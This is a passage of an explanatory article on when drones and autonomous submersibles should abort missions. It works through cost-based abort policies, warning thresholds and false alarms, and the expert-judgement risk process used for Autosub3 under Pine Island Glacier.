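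Their theorem allows the middle stage to be empty, and it appears always to be empty in the single-mission model. Turning back is worthwhile only if it improves the chance of survival by a factor of more than 1 + C_m/C_s. The size of the improvement depends on the hazard rate during the extra minutes of flying, which is highest for the worst defect. Even when the chances of surviving are tiny whether the vehicle turns back or continues, one can be many times the other. If turning back isn't worthwhile with the worst defect, it isn't worthwhile with a milder one either, and the vehicle has already reached the last stage.

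The middle stage does exist if finished work counts even when the vehicle never gets home. Suppose a drone has ten minutes of inspection left and is 25 minutes from base, with C_m = 1, C_s = 10 and a known, constant hazard rate. The table compares the expected cost of turning back with that of finishing in two cases. In the first, the pictures are stored on board. In the second, the drone transmits them, so the mission succeeds if the drone lasts ten more minutes.

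| Hazard rate per minute | Turn back | Finish, pictures on board | Finish, pictures transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 4.93 | 5.54 | 5.22 |
| 0.2 | 10.93 | 10.99 | 10.86 |

At a hazard rate of 0.02, the drone should turn back in both cases. At 0.2, it should turn back only if the pictures are stored on board. If it can transmit them, it should stay and take them, because it has a 13.5% chance of lasting another ten minutes but only a 0.7% chance of getting home. Sun and colleagues allow for something similar in an extension to several tasks, where an abort forfeits the current and later tasks but not those already finished.

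Other papers change different parts of the problem. *Optimal Condition-Based Mission Abort Decisions*, by Qiu, Maillart and colleagues, studies a vehicle whose condition the operator can observe completely, and bases the decision to abort on how long the defect has lasted. *An optimal joint maintenance and mission abort policy for a system*, by Zhao, Wei and colleagues, drops the all-or-nothing reward. Its vehicle can build up the required working time over several attempts, with maintenance along the way, so an aborted attempt isn't wasted.

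### The simulated inspection drone

Sun and colleagues tested their policy on a simulated fixed-wing drone inspecting high-voltage lines in the mountains. The drone flies 8 km to the line in 25 minutes and inspects it for 135 minutes, so the mission takes 160 minutes. The flight home takes another 25. The light gives a reading every minute. A lost drone and a failed mission each cost 2,000, though Sun and colleagues call the second figure subjective.

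These results all come from simulations in which failure rates were deliberately set higher than those of real drones. Real drones fail so rarely that most simulated missions would have ended without incident, leaving little to compare. With the constant rates used above, a drone that never turned back would be lost on about 42% of its flights.

They compared their policy with four others, each tuned to give the lowest expected cost it could:

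- The alarm count aborts after a set number of red lights within a set number of minutes.
- The remaining-life rule aborts if a cautious prediction of the drone's remaining life is shorter than the time left on the task.
- The constant-rate policy uses the full backward calculation but treats all three rates as constant.
- The one-stage policy treats only the step from defect to failure as having a constant rate.

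They ran 10,000 simulated missions per policy under each of two assumptions about how long a defect takes to cause a failure. Under the first, the times cluster around a single peak. Under the second, they cluster around two peaks. Half the defects cause failure after about 30 minutes on average, and the other half after about 160 minutes. The mean is about 96 minutes under both assumptions.

| Policy | Cost, one peak | Missions completed | Drones lost | Cost, two peaks | Missions completed | Drones lost |
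|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm count | 1,063 | 66.8% | 19.8% | 1,293 | 62.1% | 26.8% |
| Remaining life | 1,090 | 66.2% | 20.7% | 1,249 | 67.0% | 29.4% |
| Constant rate | 1,063 | 66.6% | 19.8% | 1,295 | 62.4% | 27.2% |
| One stage | 1,061 | 67.0% | 20.1% | 1,295 | 62.4% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,013 | 68.1% | 18.8% | 1,116 | 68.8% | 24.6% |

The new policy completes more missions and loses fewer drones than any of the others. With one peak, the other policies cost 4.7% to 7.5% more. That gap is modest, and the difference from the closest rival is only about two standard errors if each policy was simulated separately. With two peaks, the others cost 11.8% to 16.0% more, which is far too much to be chance.

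The gap widens because a defect's age is more informative when there are two peaks. By the simulation's formula, a defect that has lasted an hour without causing a failure has a 96% chance of being the slow kind, so finishing the mission is often worth the risk. A policy that assumes a constant failure rate treats an hour-old defect the same as a new one.

A better warning light would make little difference. When the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 30% in the one-peak case, the cost of the paper's policy rose from 997 to 1,016. Raising the rate of missed defects over the same range added about 15. The drone gets a reading every minute, so it can average out a poor light's errors fairly quickly if those errors are independent.

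In a further test, the drone had three tasks, with penalties of 500, 300 and 200 for failing to complete them. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the new policy had an average cost of 894, and the other policies' average costs were 7% to 15% higher.

All these comparisons give the new policy an advantage, because the authors designed it using the same failure-time distributions that generated the simulated failures. The operator of a real drone would have to estimate those distributions from a small number of failures. *Optimal condition-based parameter learning and mission abort decisions*, by Yang, Ma and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by combining the abort decision with learning the parameters from sensor data.

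### If a crash can hurt people on the ground

In principle, C_s can include harm to bystanders as well as the loss of the drone. But Sun and colleagues' simulation sets the cost of losing the drone no higher than the cost of failing to inspect the line, and their sensitivity tests raise C_s to at most four times C_m. A crash that kills someone could cost thousands of times as much as a missed inspection.

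Raising C_s changes the policy's thresholds but not its basic shape. The drone should turn back on weaker evidence, and the final period in which it should ignore a confirmed defect gets shorter. With the constant rates used above, that period changes as follows.

| Cost of a crash, as a multiple of C_m | Final period in which a confirmed defect shouldn't cause an abort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 minutes |
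| 4 | 21 minutes |
| 10 | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 1 minute |

The advice "never abort near the end" is therefore much weaker for a drone that flies over people. It is still correct within the model, because the drone has to fly home either way and the only decision is whether to fly another minute first.

With a higher C_s, the drone may also do better to stay on the ground, which costs only C_m. When C_m is 500 and C_s is four times that, the new policy costs 494 in the one-peak case, slightly less than staying on the ground, while the other four policies all cost more than 500. In the two-peak case, even the new policy costs 502. If C_s is any higher, this drone shouldn't take off.

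That conclusion depends on the raised failure rates. At the accident rate of American emergency medical helicopters, a drone would have about a 0.014% chance of an accident on a flight of this length, so the flight would be worth making unless a crash cost more than about 7,000 times as much as a failed inspection. The simulation is useful for comparing policies, but its thresholds shouldn't go into a real drone.

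A larger C_s can't fix the model's other limitation, which is that a crash costs the same wherever it happens. Suppose a delivery drone has passed over a town and has only open country between it and its destination. It has a 5% chance of failing if it turns back and a 20% chance if it continues, with C_m = 1. If every crash costs 10, turning back costs 1.5 on average and continuing costs 2.2, so the drone should turn back. If a crash on the way back costs 50, because much of the route is over houses, turning back costs 3.5 and the drone should carry on. The comparison needs a separate crash cost for each route:

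C_m + C_a·p_a < (C_m + C_c)·p_c

Here C_a is the average cost of a crash after turning back, and C_c is the average cost of one after continuing. Raising a single C_s to reflect the danger to the town would instead make turning back look even better. No choice of C_a can settle the moral question of whether anyone should trade injuries against deliveries in this way.

The drone may also have better options than the two in the model. Suppose a defective drone has to cross a town to get home. It has a 5% chance of failing on the way, and a crash there would cost 1,000. Turning back costs 51 on average. Landing in an empty field costs 11 even if it wrecks the drone, with 10 for the drone and 1 for the mission. Sun and colleagues say that choosing sites where a drone can land safely after an abort becomes crucial when its battery limits its range, and they leave that problem for future research.

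## Which warning signs should trigger an abort, and at what level?

Calculating an abort policy from a drone's beliefs, as Sun and colleagues do, requires a full statistical description of how the drone fails. Most published rules need much less. The vehicle tracks one quantity, such as the number of shocks so far, and aborts when that quantity passes a *cut-off threshold*. The engineer has to choose the quantity first and then the threshold.

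### What each trigger leaves out

A rule that counts shocks usually has a time limit too, so the vehicle aborts at its m-th shock only if that shock comes early enough. Levitin and colleagues assume that all shocks are equally severe and that the vehicle notices every one. Sun and colleagues object that real shocks are hard to define and that their size often matters. The count also ignores how close together the shocks come, although three in the past minute suggest a rougher flight ahead than three spread over an hour.

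A short time between shocks suggests a high shock rate, but the latest gap doesn't show how much damage earlier shocks did. Judged by that gap alone, a drone that has survived five shocks and then had a quiet spell seems as safe as an undamaged one.

The level of degradation, such as the drift in a navigation unit, measures damage directly but doesn't show how quickly it occurred. A bearing that has used up 70% of its allowed wear is more worrying if it did so in ten minutes than in a year. Yang and colleagues therefore combine the level with the system's age in their study of drones' inertial navigation systems, which work out position from the drone's own movements. They choose the wear and age limits by comparing the losses from failed missions and lost drones. The drone should abort when wear is high at a young age, because this means it is wearing fast. Wear can also pass its limit unnoticed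 between two inspections, so Zhao, Sun and colleagues plan the inspections and the abort rule together in *Optimal inspection and mission abort policies for systems subject to degradation*.

Qiu and colleagues use the time since a defect appeared, which doesn't measure how bad the defect is and may not even show which vehicle is in more danger. If defective drones fail at a constant rate, an old defect is no worse than a new one, and in Sun and colleagues' two-peak simulation, an hour-old defect is usually the kind that leads to failure slowly. *Designing mission abort strategies based on early-warning information* (Yang, Sun and Ye, 2020) instead bases the decision on when in the mission the warning arrives. The operator either aborts at once or ignores the warning.

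Failed components are easy to count, but the count doesn't show which ones failed. A count of two could mean the vehicle has lost two spare lamps or both flight computers.

The predicted remaining life combines the level of damage with how fast it is growing, and the vehicle aborts if the prediction is shorter than the time left on the task. A single predicted value leaves out the spread of possible lifetimes, such as the gap between fast and slow defects in the two-peak simulation. Sun and colleagues' remaining-life rule was the best of the four simpler rules in the two-peak simulation and the worst in the one-peak simulation, so an engineer can't rank triggers without knowing how the vehicle tends to fail.

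### Three ways to choose the threshold

Once the engineer has a trigger, there are three common ways to set its level:

- Maximise the probability of mission success while keeping survival above a required level.
- Maximise survival while keeping mission success above a required level.
- Minimise the expected cost of failed missions and lost vehicles.

The answers can differ widely, as a system of ten identical components shows. Karimi and colleagues describe such a system by its *signature*, which lists the probability that the system fails at the first component failure, at the second, and so on. Suppose a drone needs its only flight computer and at least one of its two radios, and the three parts are equally likely to fail in any order. There is a 1/3 probability that the computer fails first, which is fatal. Otherwise the second failure is fatal, because it removes either the computer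 or the last radio. The signature is therefore (1/3, 2/3, 0).

In the ten-component system, the first component failure never causes the system to fail, the second does with probability 4/45, and the system never survives the seventh. Karimi and colleagues combine the signature with the distribution of component lifetimes to calculate the odds for each possible threshold. In this example, the components last 10 time units on average, the mission takes 4, and the rescue takes 0.2.

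| Abort at failure number | Mission success | System survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.859 |
| 3 | 0.290 | 0.719 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.585 |
| 6 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Never | 0.581 | 0.581 |

(The published survival figures are up to three percentage points too low, because the formula requires components that have already failed to last through the rescue. Correcting them changes none of the choices below.)

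If the owner requires a 65% chance of survival, the system should abort at the third failure, which gives it a 29% chance of completing the mission. If the owner instead requires a 50% chance of completing the mission, the system should abort at the fifth failure.

To minimise expected cost, let M be the probability of mission success and S the probability of survival. With C_m and C_s as before, the expected cost is

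C_m(1 − M) + C_s(1 − S)

If losing the system costs less than about 1.5 times as much as failing the mission, the cheapest rule is never to abort; above that ratio, it is to abort at the first failure. No threshold in between is ever the cheapest. At a ratio of about 1.5, either rule costs slightly more than failing the mission (C_m), so the owner would do better not to start the mission.

The best threshold jumps because each further gain in survival requires giving up less mission success. Lowering the threshold from the fifth failure to the fourth gives up 2.6 percentage points of mission success for each point of survival gained. The next three steps give up 1.8, 1.3 and 0.9 points, so if the first step is worthwhile, the others are too.

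A survival requirement can lead to a middle abort threshold, but it can't show whether the mission is worth attempting. When Karimi and colleagues lengthen the mission to 10 time units, they can still meet the 0.65 survival requirement, but the chance of completing the mission is less than 1%.

Karimi and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that uses only the signature. An expert picks a limit q, and the system aborts at the first failure count for which the chance that the system is already down exceeds q. With q = 0.7, it aborts at the fifth failure. By then 87% of systems are already down, so aborting would rarely save anything. The signature is also less useful for a real drone, because its motors, batteries and radios don't have identical lifetimes.

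The expected-cost method can include more than two costs. Levitin, Xing and Dai (2024), in *Multi-attempt missions with multiple rescue options*, add the cost of the rescue itself. Their delivery drone can try again after a successful rescue. It has four rescue options, which differ in altitude, speed and how much of the payload they save. For each attempt, they choose the shock threshold and the rescue option together.

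### A delivery drone that doesn't know the shock rate

*A new self-adaptive mission aborting policy* models a delivery drone with an emergency landing site 3 km to the side of its route, at the 4 km mark. The shock rate is unknown, and Levitin and colleagues treat every rate from one to seven shocks an hour as equally likely. They compare two abort rules, each set to maximize the chance of mission success while meeting a survival requirement.

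The best shock-count rule they found always uses a single shock, so only the length of the window varies.

The adaptive rule also lets the drone abort at its second shock if that shock follows the first too closely. The later the first shock comes, the shorter the gap needed for the drone to continue, because a late first shock suggests a calm flight. With required survival at 0.90, for example, the drone aborts if the first shock comes within 44 seconds of take-off. If the first shock comes later than that, the drone still aborts when the second comes within about 5 minutes 17 seconds of take-off.

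In the table, the price is the number of percentage points of mission success given up for the latest extra point of required survival.

| Required survival | Window for the first shock (count rule) | Success, count rule | Price | Success, adaptive rule | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | under 1 second | 0.928 | – | 0.930 | – |
| 0.88 | 15 seconds | 0.916 | 1.2 | 0.924 | 0.6 |
| 0.89 | 51 seconds | 0.886 | 3.0 | 0.900 | 2.4 |
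| 0.90 | 94 seconds | 0.851 | 3.5 | 0.865 | 3.5 |
| 0.91 | 137 seconds | 0.818 | 3.3 | 0.824 | 4.1 |

Under the adaptive rule, the price rises at every step. Under the count rule it seems to dip at the end, but only because that rule overshoots some of the requirements. At the lowest one, for instance, it achieves 0.877 instead of 0.87. Per point of survival actually achieved, the count rule's prices are 3.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.7. (Economists call a price like this the shadow price of the requirement.)

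This is because later aborts save fewer drones. At seven shocks an hour, a drone that has just survived a shock at take-off has a 78% chance of completing the delivery and a 95% chance of landing safely if it aborts. Out of 100 such drones, aborting saves about 17 and gives up 78 deliveries. A drone that survives its first shock after 137 seconds has less of the flight left, so it is more likely to finish. Aborting then saves about 13 drones in 100 and gives up 83 deliveries.

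When each additional drone saved means giving up more deliveries than the last, minimising expected cost can produce a window of moderate length, which it couldn't for the ten-component system. If the shock rate really is seven an hour, the drone should never abort after its first shock unless losing it costs at least 4.7 times as much as a failed delivery. If losing it costs 6.4 times as much, the best window is 137 seconds.

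The table's ratios of success lost to survival gained can't replace that calculation, because they compare survival at the worst shock rate with success averaged over all the rates. At seven shocks an hour, the 137-second rule lowers success by about five points for each point it adds to survival, compared with never aborting. At one shock an hour, it lowers success by 3.4 points and raises survival by less than a tenth of a point, a loss of nearly 50 points of success per point of survival.

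The adaptive rule lets the drone respond to the shock rate it meets, but its advantage is at most 1.4 points, partly because one shock is weak evidence about the rate. The average estimate before take-off is four an hour. A shock immediately after take-off raises it to about 4.8, and a first shock after eight minutes raises it to about 4.4. The rule also adapts very little in the bottom three rows. The permitted gap there shrinks by almost exactly one second for every second the first shock is delayed, so the drone in effect aborts if its second shock comes before a fixed time. A count rule with a separate deadline for each shock would do the same.

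Levitin and colleagues found that the adaptive rule's advantage grows as the range of possible rates widens. But some of the measured advantage may come from the search for the best settings, because their paper gives two different scores for the adaptive rule, 0.865 and 0.858, on the same problem with required survival at 0.90.

At seven shocks an hour, recalculating the count rule from the paper's formulas gives a survival rate about one percentage point below the reported figure, so the drone would narrowly miss its requirements. The differences between rows hardly change, so they are more reliable than the absolute values.

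The best window also depends heavily on how much damage each shock does. In the main example, each shock multiplies the drone's chance of surviving the next one by 0.90. If that factor were 0.96, the best window for a required survival probability of 0.90 would shrink from 94 seconds to less than one second, and expected success would rise from 0.851 to 0.940.

### False alarms and missed alarms

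The signal that a threshold relies on may also be wrong. NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket designed to carry crews, uses *abort triggers*, combinations of sensors and software that detect dangerous conditions. In *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, Melcher, Cruz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A false alarm recommends an abort when there is no danger, which can end the mission unnecessarily. A missed alarm occurs when the trigger doesn't detect a real danger, and can lead to the crew's death.

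One example is a trigger for low pressure in a propellant tank. Computers average the readings from four sensors and recommend an abort if the average stays below the threshold for a set time. Suppose the normal pressure is 100, the sensors read from 0 to 200, and the threshold is 60. If two sensors fail to zero, the average drops to 50 and the crew abort a healthy rocket. A single fault could cause both failures, because the sensors share electronics in pairs. If a real leak lowers the pressure to 40 while one sensor sticks at 200, the average is 80 and the computers don't recommend an abort.

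Lowering the threshold to 45 would prevent that false alarm, but the trigger would miss more leaks. Melcher and colleagues study software meant to reduce both errors by discarding suspect readings before the computers average them.

When better sensing isn't available, the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a healthy drone motor runs at 70°C on average and a defective one at 90°C, both with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10°C, and 1% of motors are defective. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and B the cost of a missed one. The drone should abort at any temperature for which the expected cost of ignoring a defect, 0.01 × B × (the likelihood of that reading from a defective motor), is greater than 0.99 × A × (its likelihood from a healthy one). With these numbers, the threshold in degrees is

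80 + 5 ln(99A/B)

| Cost of a missed alarm, as a multiple of a false one | Abort above | Healthy drones that abort | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103°C | 0.05% | 90% |
| 10 | 91°C | 1.6% | 56% |
| 100 | 80°C | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 68°C | 56% | 2% |

Each tenfold rise in the harm from a missed alarm lowers the abort threshold by about 11.5°C. If a missed alarm and a false alarm do equal harm, the drone should use a threshold that misses nine defects in ten, because defects are so rare that most moderately hot motors are healthy.

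A missed alarm usually costs much less than a crash, because a defective drone may finish safely if it carries on and may crash on the way home if it turns back. In the constant-rate version of Sun and colleagues' model, an hour into the mission, a false alarm adds 988 to the expected cost and a missed alarm adds only 452. An engineer who set the cost of a missed alarm at 2,000, the full cost of a crash, would make the drone turn back far too readily.

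A drone can also wait for several readings before it aborts. If the readings of Sun and colleagues' warning light are independent, three reds in a row occur with probability 1.8% on a healthy drone and 73% on a defective one. Requiring four reds out of five gives a similar false alarm rate of 1.9% and catches 92% of defects, but can add up to two minutes of flying before the abort. Most healthy drones would still turn back at some point in a 160-minute flight under this rule, because each new reading is another chance for a false alarm. The threshold therefore has to suit the number of readings in the whole mission.

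### Whether the rules work on real vehicles

Nobody seems to have published a test of these rules on field data in 2025 or 2026, and Rodrigues and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used them in practice up to early 2023. Sun and colleagues estimated their light's error rates from a dataset of readings from healthy and defective drones, but they simulated the flights. Levitin and colleagues say they used no data for the delivery drone. Melcher and colleagues mixed published reliability figures with fictitious ones because they couldn't release NASA's own.

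A field test would be difficult even for an operator with good records, partly because failures are rare. If a drone turns back and lands safely, mechanics can check whether the defect was real, so the operator can calculate a false alarm rate. But they can't tell whether the drone would have crashed if it had carried on, so the operator can't tell how many drones the rule saved. To find out, the operator would have to keep some drones flying despite warnings, which would be hard to justify anywhere a crash could hurt someone.

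## Who decides how much risk of loss is acceptable?

Levitin and colleagues set their delivery drone's required survival probability at values from 0.87 to 0.91 to study the effects. The owner of a real vehicle has to choose a figure and risk the vehicle on it. Britain's National Oceanography Centre did this for its submersible Autosub3 before sending it under an Antarctic glacier in 2009. The centre's engineers published the limits on acceptable risk, their risk estimates and the outcome.

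### The loss of Autosub2

The centre had already lost one submersible this way. On 16 February 2005, Autosub2 disappeared beneath 250 metres of ice, about 15 km from the seaward edge of the Fimbulisen ice shelf. An ice shelf is the floating extension of an ice sheet, and a vehicle that breaks down under one can't surface. A crew might reach the stranded vehicle with a remotely operated one if it is within a few hundred metres of the shelf's edge. If it is further in, the crew would have to know its exact position and drill through the ice.

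The board of inquiry had no wreck to examine, so it could only estimate what had gone wrong. Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, gives an abort command and a loss of power as equally likely explanations. In open water, a submersible that aborts rises to the surface, where a ship can collect it, but under an ice shelf it rises against the ice. The board thought the original fault most probably arose in manufacture or assembly (52%) or in maintenance (25%), so it was probably present before the launch.

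The board accepted that the engineers had followed sound practice, but it considered their lack of a formal procedure for assessing risk a major management weakness. It recommended a risk management strategy suited to the team and a reliability analysis before any further Autosub campaign.

### An owner, a scientist and a team of engineers

Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Towards a risk management process for autonomous underwater vehicles*, supplied the strategy. It has eleven phases, but the decision depends on four steps:

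1. The vehicle's *responsible owner* sets an acceptable probability of losing it on the campaign.
2. The lead scientist lists the missions wanted, with the distance and surroundings of each (open water, coast, sea ice or ice shelf).
3. The engineers estimate the probability of loss for that list.
4. If the estimate is below the owner's limit, the campaign goes ahead. If it is above, the team reduces the risk or removes missions from the list.

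Who acts as the owner depends on who holds the vehicle. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, suggest the chief financial officer in a company and the director in a shared research facility such as the Southampton centre. If a research grant paid for the vehicle, the owner is likely to be the lead scientist, perhaps with oversight from the head of department. The person who sets the limit on risk is then also the person who wants the data, which weakens the main safeguard in the process.

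### Turning costs into a limit

Griffiths and Trembanis, in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, say the owner's limit comes purely from financial considerations, including the vehicle's capital and operating costs, its use to date and the owner's appetite for risk. Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, also list replacement costs.

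A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such inputs can produce a percentage. Suppose a submersible cost £2 million and has used up half its working life, so its book value is £1 million. If the owner will bear an expected loss of £200,000 on one campaign, the acceptable probability of loss is 200,000/1,000,000, or 20%. For a new vehicle, valued at the full £2 million, it would be 10%. The £200,000 is the owner's appetite for risk and can't be calculated from the other figures.

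Depreciation can mislead an owner here, because a vehicle's value in the accounts leaves out the work it could still do. Neither list of inputs includes the value of the data, although the marginal rule for the lake-bed submersible depended on it.

Yield does seem to affect the limit indirectly. The centre's director accepted a 10% chance of loss for a plan with three missions under ice and 23% for a plan with nine. Brito and colleagues explain that the limits allow for the number of missions and their surroundings. If the limit for each of the four plans is spread evenly over its under-ice missions, the director was in effect accepting a 2.9% to 3.7% risk of loss each time Autosub3 went under the ice.

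### Eight experts and sixty-three faults

The engineers had never lost Autosub3, so they couldn't estimate the probability of loss by counting past losses. They had a list of 63 faults from its missions between 2005 and 2007, which were all in water where a ship could recover it. For each fault, they needed to estimate the probability that it would have destroyed the vehicle somewhere else.

Gwyn Griffiths had first judged alone how likely each fault was to lead to the loss of the vehicle, and critics called the method too insular. The centre then asked outside experts to judge this for each of four environments. Eight people answered, giving 1,863 of a possible 2,016 judgements. Their experience ranged from eighteen months to twenty years. Two more answered a differently worded version of the question, and their answers were not used in the final estimate.

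The experts often disagreed because they had imagined different situations. In one fault, the submersible headed off in the wrong direction. One expert put the chance of loss in open water at 80%, assuming it was 15 km away and nobody was tracking it. Several others assumed that the tracking and abort systems still worked, and gave low figures. In another case, the crew found loose rudder parts before launch and fixed them. Six experts put the risk below 1%, while the other two put it much higher because they assumed the crew had missed the problem. Brito and colleagues recommended sixteen sets of corrections, nearly all to clear up misunderstandings of this kind, but calculated their 2008 estimates from the original answers.

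Some disagreements were about which waters were more dangerous. One expert thought a runaway submersible was safer near the coast because somebody might find it on a beach. Others thought the coast was more dangerous because of rocks and ships.

To combine the answers, Brito and colleagues used a weighted average called a *linear opinion pool*. If expert i gives a probability pᵢ and rates their own confidence as wᵢ, from 1 to 5, the combined probability is

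p = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ

Brito and colleagues also tried a logarithmic pool, which raises each probability to the power wᵢ/Σwᵢ and multiplies the results. For one homing failure under an ice shelf, the experts' answers ran from 1% to 90%. The linear pool gave a little under a half and the logarithmic pool about a quarter. If any expert answers zero, the logarithmic pool gives zero whatever the others answer. That would have happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water, so they rejected the method.

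However, they divided the eight experts into "optimists" and "pessimists" for each environment and made a separate estimate from each group. For ice shelves, there were two optimists and six pessimists. The division is rough. One pessimist's answers averaged 7%, while one optimist's averaged 20%. The optimists were also not more optimistic about every fault. When the line of a recovery float jammed the propeller, they gave a 98% chance of loss under an ice shelf, and the pessimists gave 83%.

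### From faults to a survival curve

These judgements say how dangerous each fault would be, but the director needed to know the chance of losing the submersible over a given distance. Medical statisticians have a standard tool for this, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which they use to work out how long patients survive. It needs to know whether each patient died, and here the experts had supplied only probabilities of death. Brito and colleagues therefore extended it to

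S(r) = Π(1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ)

where S(r) is the chance of surviving a distance r, and the product covers every fault that appeared before that distance. Pᵢ is the experts' probability that the fault would be fatal, and nᵢ is the number of cases on record that had lasted at least that far. A fault with a 48% chance of being fatal, when 30 cases remain, lowers the survival curve by 1.6%. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, later added formulas for the curve's confidence limits.

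The optimists' curve for ice shelves falls by about ten percentage points over the first 30 km and by only about two over the next 70. To calculate with it, the engineers fitted a smooth Weibull curve,

S(r) = exp(−(r/a)ᵇ)

in which the hazard falls with distance if b is below 1. In the version that Brito and Griffiths published after the campaign, a is 3,055 km and b is 0.57. The chance of loss is about 9% over the first 50 km and 4.5% over the next 50.

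### Why run a trial before every mission

If the danger is greatest at the start, the submersible can face the start somewhere safe. The engineers proposed that before each mission Autosub3 should cover a set *trial distance* in water where the ship could recover it. If something broke, they would lose time instead of the vehicle. After a trial of y km, the chance of loss over d km under the ice is

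1 − S(y + d)/S(y)

On the curve above, a 100 km run under an ice shelf carries a 13% chance of loss with no trial, 8% after a trial of 48 km and 7% after one of 96 km. A trial would not change the risk if the hazard were constant, because a vehicle that survived it would face the same risk as before, and would increase the risk if the hazard were rising, because it would use up some of the vehicle's safest hours.

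A falling hazard is plausible if most dangerous faults come from assembly or maintenance, as the inquiry suspected for Autosub2. Such faults tend to show early, as with the lake-bed submersible's badly fitted seals. The crew may make a new mistake each time they open the vehicle or change its batteries, which is a reason to repeat the trial before every mission.

The campaign was to study how warm water reaches the underside of Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. Adrian Jenkins, the lead scientist, asked for either a minimum or a full set of missions, and either set would involve more travel under ice if sea ice lay in front of the glacier. The table shows the first estimates from the Weibull curves and the trial distances that Brito and colleagues recommended.

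| Plan | Missions under ice | Owner's limit | Optimists' first estimate | Pessimists' first estimate | Recommended trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 3 | 10% | 29% | 63% | 28 km |
| Minimum, 30 km of sea ice | 6 | 17% | 47% | 85% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 6 | 20% | 57% | 90% | 43 km |
| Full, 30 km of sea ice | 9 | 23% | 72% | 97% | 48 km |

Every first estimate was above the director's limit, even those based on the optimists' answers. The engineers then redesigned an actuator that had failed, removed its faults from the record and assumed that Autosub3 would complete some further trial runs successfully. They chose each trial distance to bring the estimate down to the limit. The report's headline estimates therefore match the director's limits of 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, and they use only the optimists' answers. A second calculation included reliability trials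 from summer 2008, which had revealed one serious fault, and required trial distances of 30 to 53 km.

Brito and colleagues didn't recommend longer trials, because these would use more ship time than was needed to meet the limit. By their own figures, extending the trial from 28 to 48 km would have cut the risk of the smallest plan from 10% to about 3.5%. At Autosub3's usual speed, that would add a little over three hours per mission, a small expense relative to the vehicle's value. An owner who weighed risk against cost, instead of only checking that the risk was within the limit, would probably have chosen the longer trial.

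The claimed benefit of the longer trial is probably an error, though. The calculation seems to count the trial as part of the distance under the ice, so a 48 km trial leaves only 12 km of risk in a 60 km mission. If the submersible runs the trial first and then the full 60 km, an extra 20 km of trial cannot cut the risk by as much as a third on any Weibull curve with a falling hazard. On the curve published after the campaign, the extra distance cuts the risk from about 17% to 15%.

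The effect is larger for the full plan without sea ice. With a 43 km trial and the open-water missions left out, the same curve gives a risk of about 23% if the trial counts towards the distance under the ice and about 37% if it doesn't. The second figure is well above the director's limit of 20%.

### Under Pine Island Glacier

The expedition reached the glacier in January 2009 and found no sea ice, which was unusual. The team decided to run the minimum set first and then the rest of the full set. After a test dive, Autosub3 completed three successful missions, each covering 60 km under the ice. The first began with a two-hour test run and a check of the data. Brito and Griffiths don't say how much of each mission counted as the trial distance.

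On the fourth mission under the ice, Autosub3 had gone 55 km in when its collision avoidance failed and it aborted. It hit the ice and damaged its nose, but returned to the meeting point in open water. Three of the centre's own experts later estimated a 58% chance that such a fault would lose the vehicle. A trial in open water could hardly have revealed this danger, since there was no ice overhead to hit. The 63 faults had the same limitation because they also came from open water.

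The same mission had discovered a ridge about 300 metres high on the sea bed beneath the glacier. Jenkins asked for two more missions to study it, each travelling about 100 km under the ice. Although the submersible looked less reliable after the collision, the ridge had made further data more valuable.

The engineers repaired the damage, added the new fault to their model and estimated the risk of loss after a 48 km trial at about 5% for each mission, or 9% for the two together. The published curve gives these figures only if the trial counts as part of the 100 km. If the whole 100 km comes after the trial, the risks are about 8% and 15%. The director saw the lower figures and authorised both missions. After another test dive, Autosub3 completed them and returned, having travelled a total of 510 km under the ice shelf.

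The centre used the process again when it sent Autosub3 back to Pine Island Glacier in 2013, according to *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*. The same paper cautions against reducing the experts' answers to a single probability per environment, because that would give a false sense of confidence.

### What one return can show

Brito and Griffiths write that Autosub3 survived because it was reliable. Its return is weak evidence of reliability, because a vehicle with a 20% chance of loss comes back four times out of five, and one with a 37% chance nearly two times out of three.

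Suppose an owner initially thinks a campaign's true risk of loss is equally likely to be 5%, 20% or 50%. If the risk is the same each time, Bayes' theorem gives the owner's new probabilities after different results.

| Result | Risk is 5% | Risk is 20% | Risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One return | 42% | 36% | 22% |
| One loss | 7% | 27% | 67% |
| One return and one loss | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Five returns | 68% | 29% | 3% |

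A single loss changes the owner's view of the risk far more than a single return does, because losses are rarer under the two lower estimates. Even after a loss, there is still a 27% chance that the estimate of 20% was right. The University of Gothenburg's submersible Ran returned from surveying the water under the Dotson Ice Shelf in West Antarctica in 2022, then disappeared there in January 2024. Taken alone, those two campaigns fit a 20% risk of loss nearly as well as a 50% risk.

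A submersible would have to return from about ten comparable campaigns in a row for its record to favour a 20% risk of loss over a 37% risk by ten to one. No owner is likely to get that many from one submersible, since engineers repair and change it after each campaign. Past experience with other vehicles varies too much to make up for the missing evidence. Before 2009, two submersibles had attempted missions under ice shelves, and their operators lost one on its first such mission and the other, Autosub2, on its second. Yet Griffiths and Trembanis believed that about 150 vehicles made by Hydroid had worked in open water, near coasts and under sea ice without any being lost.

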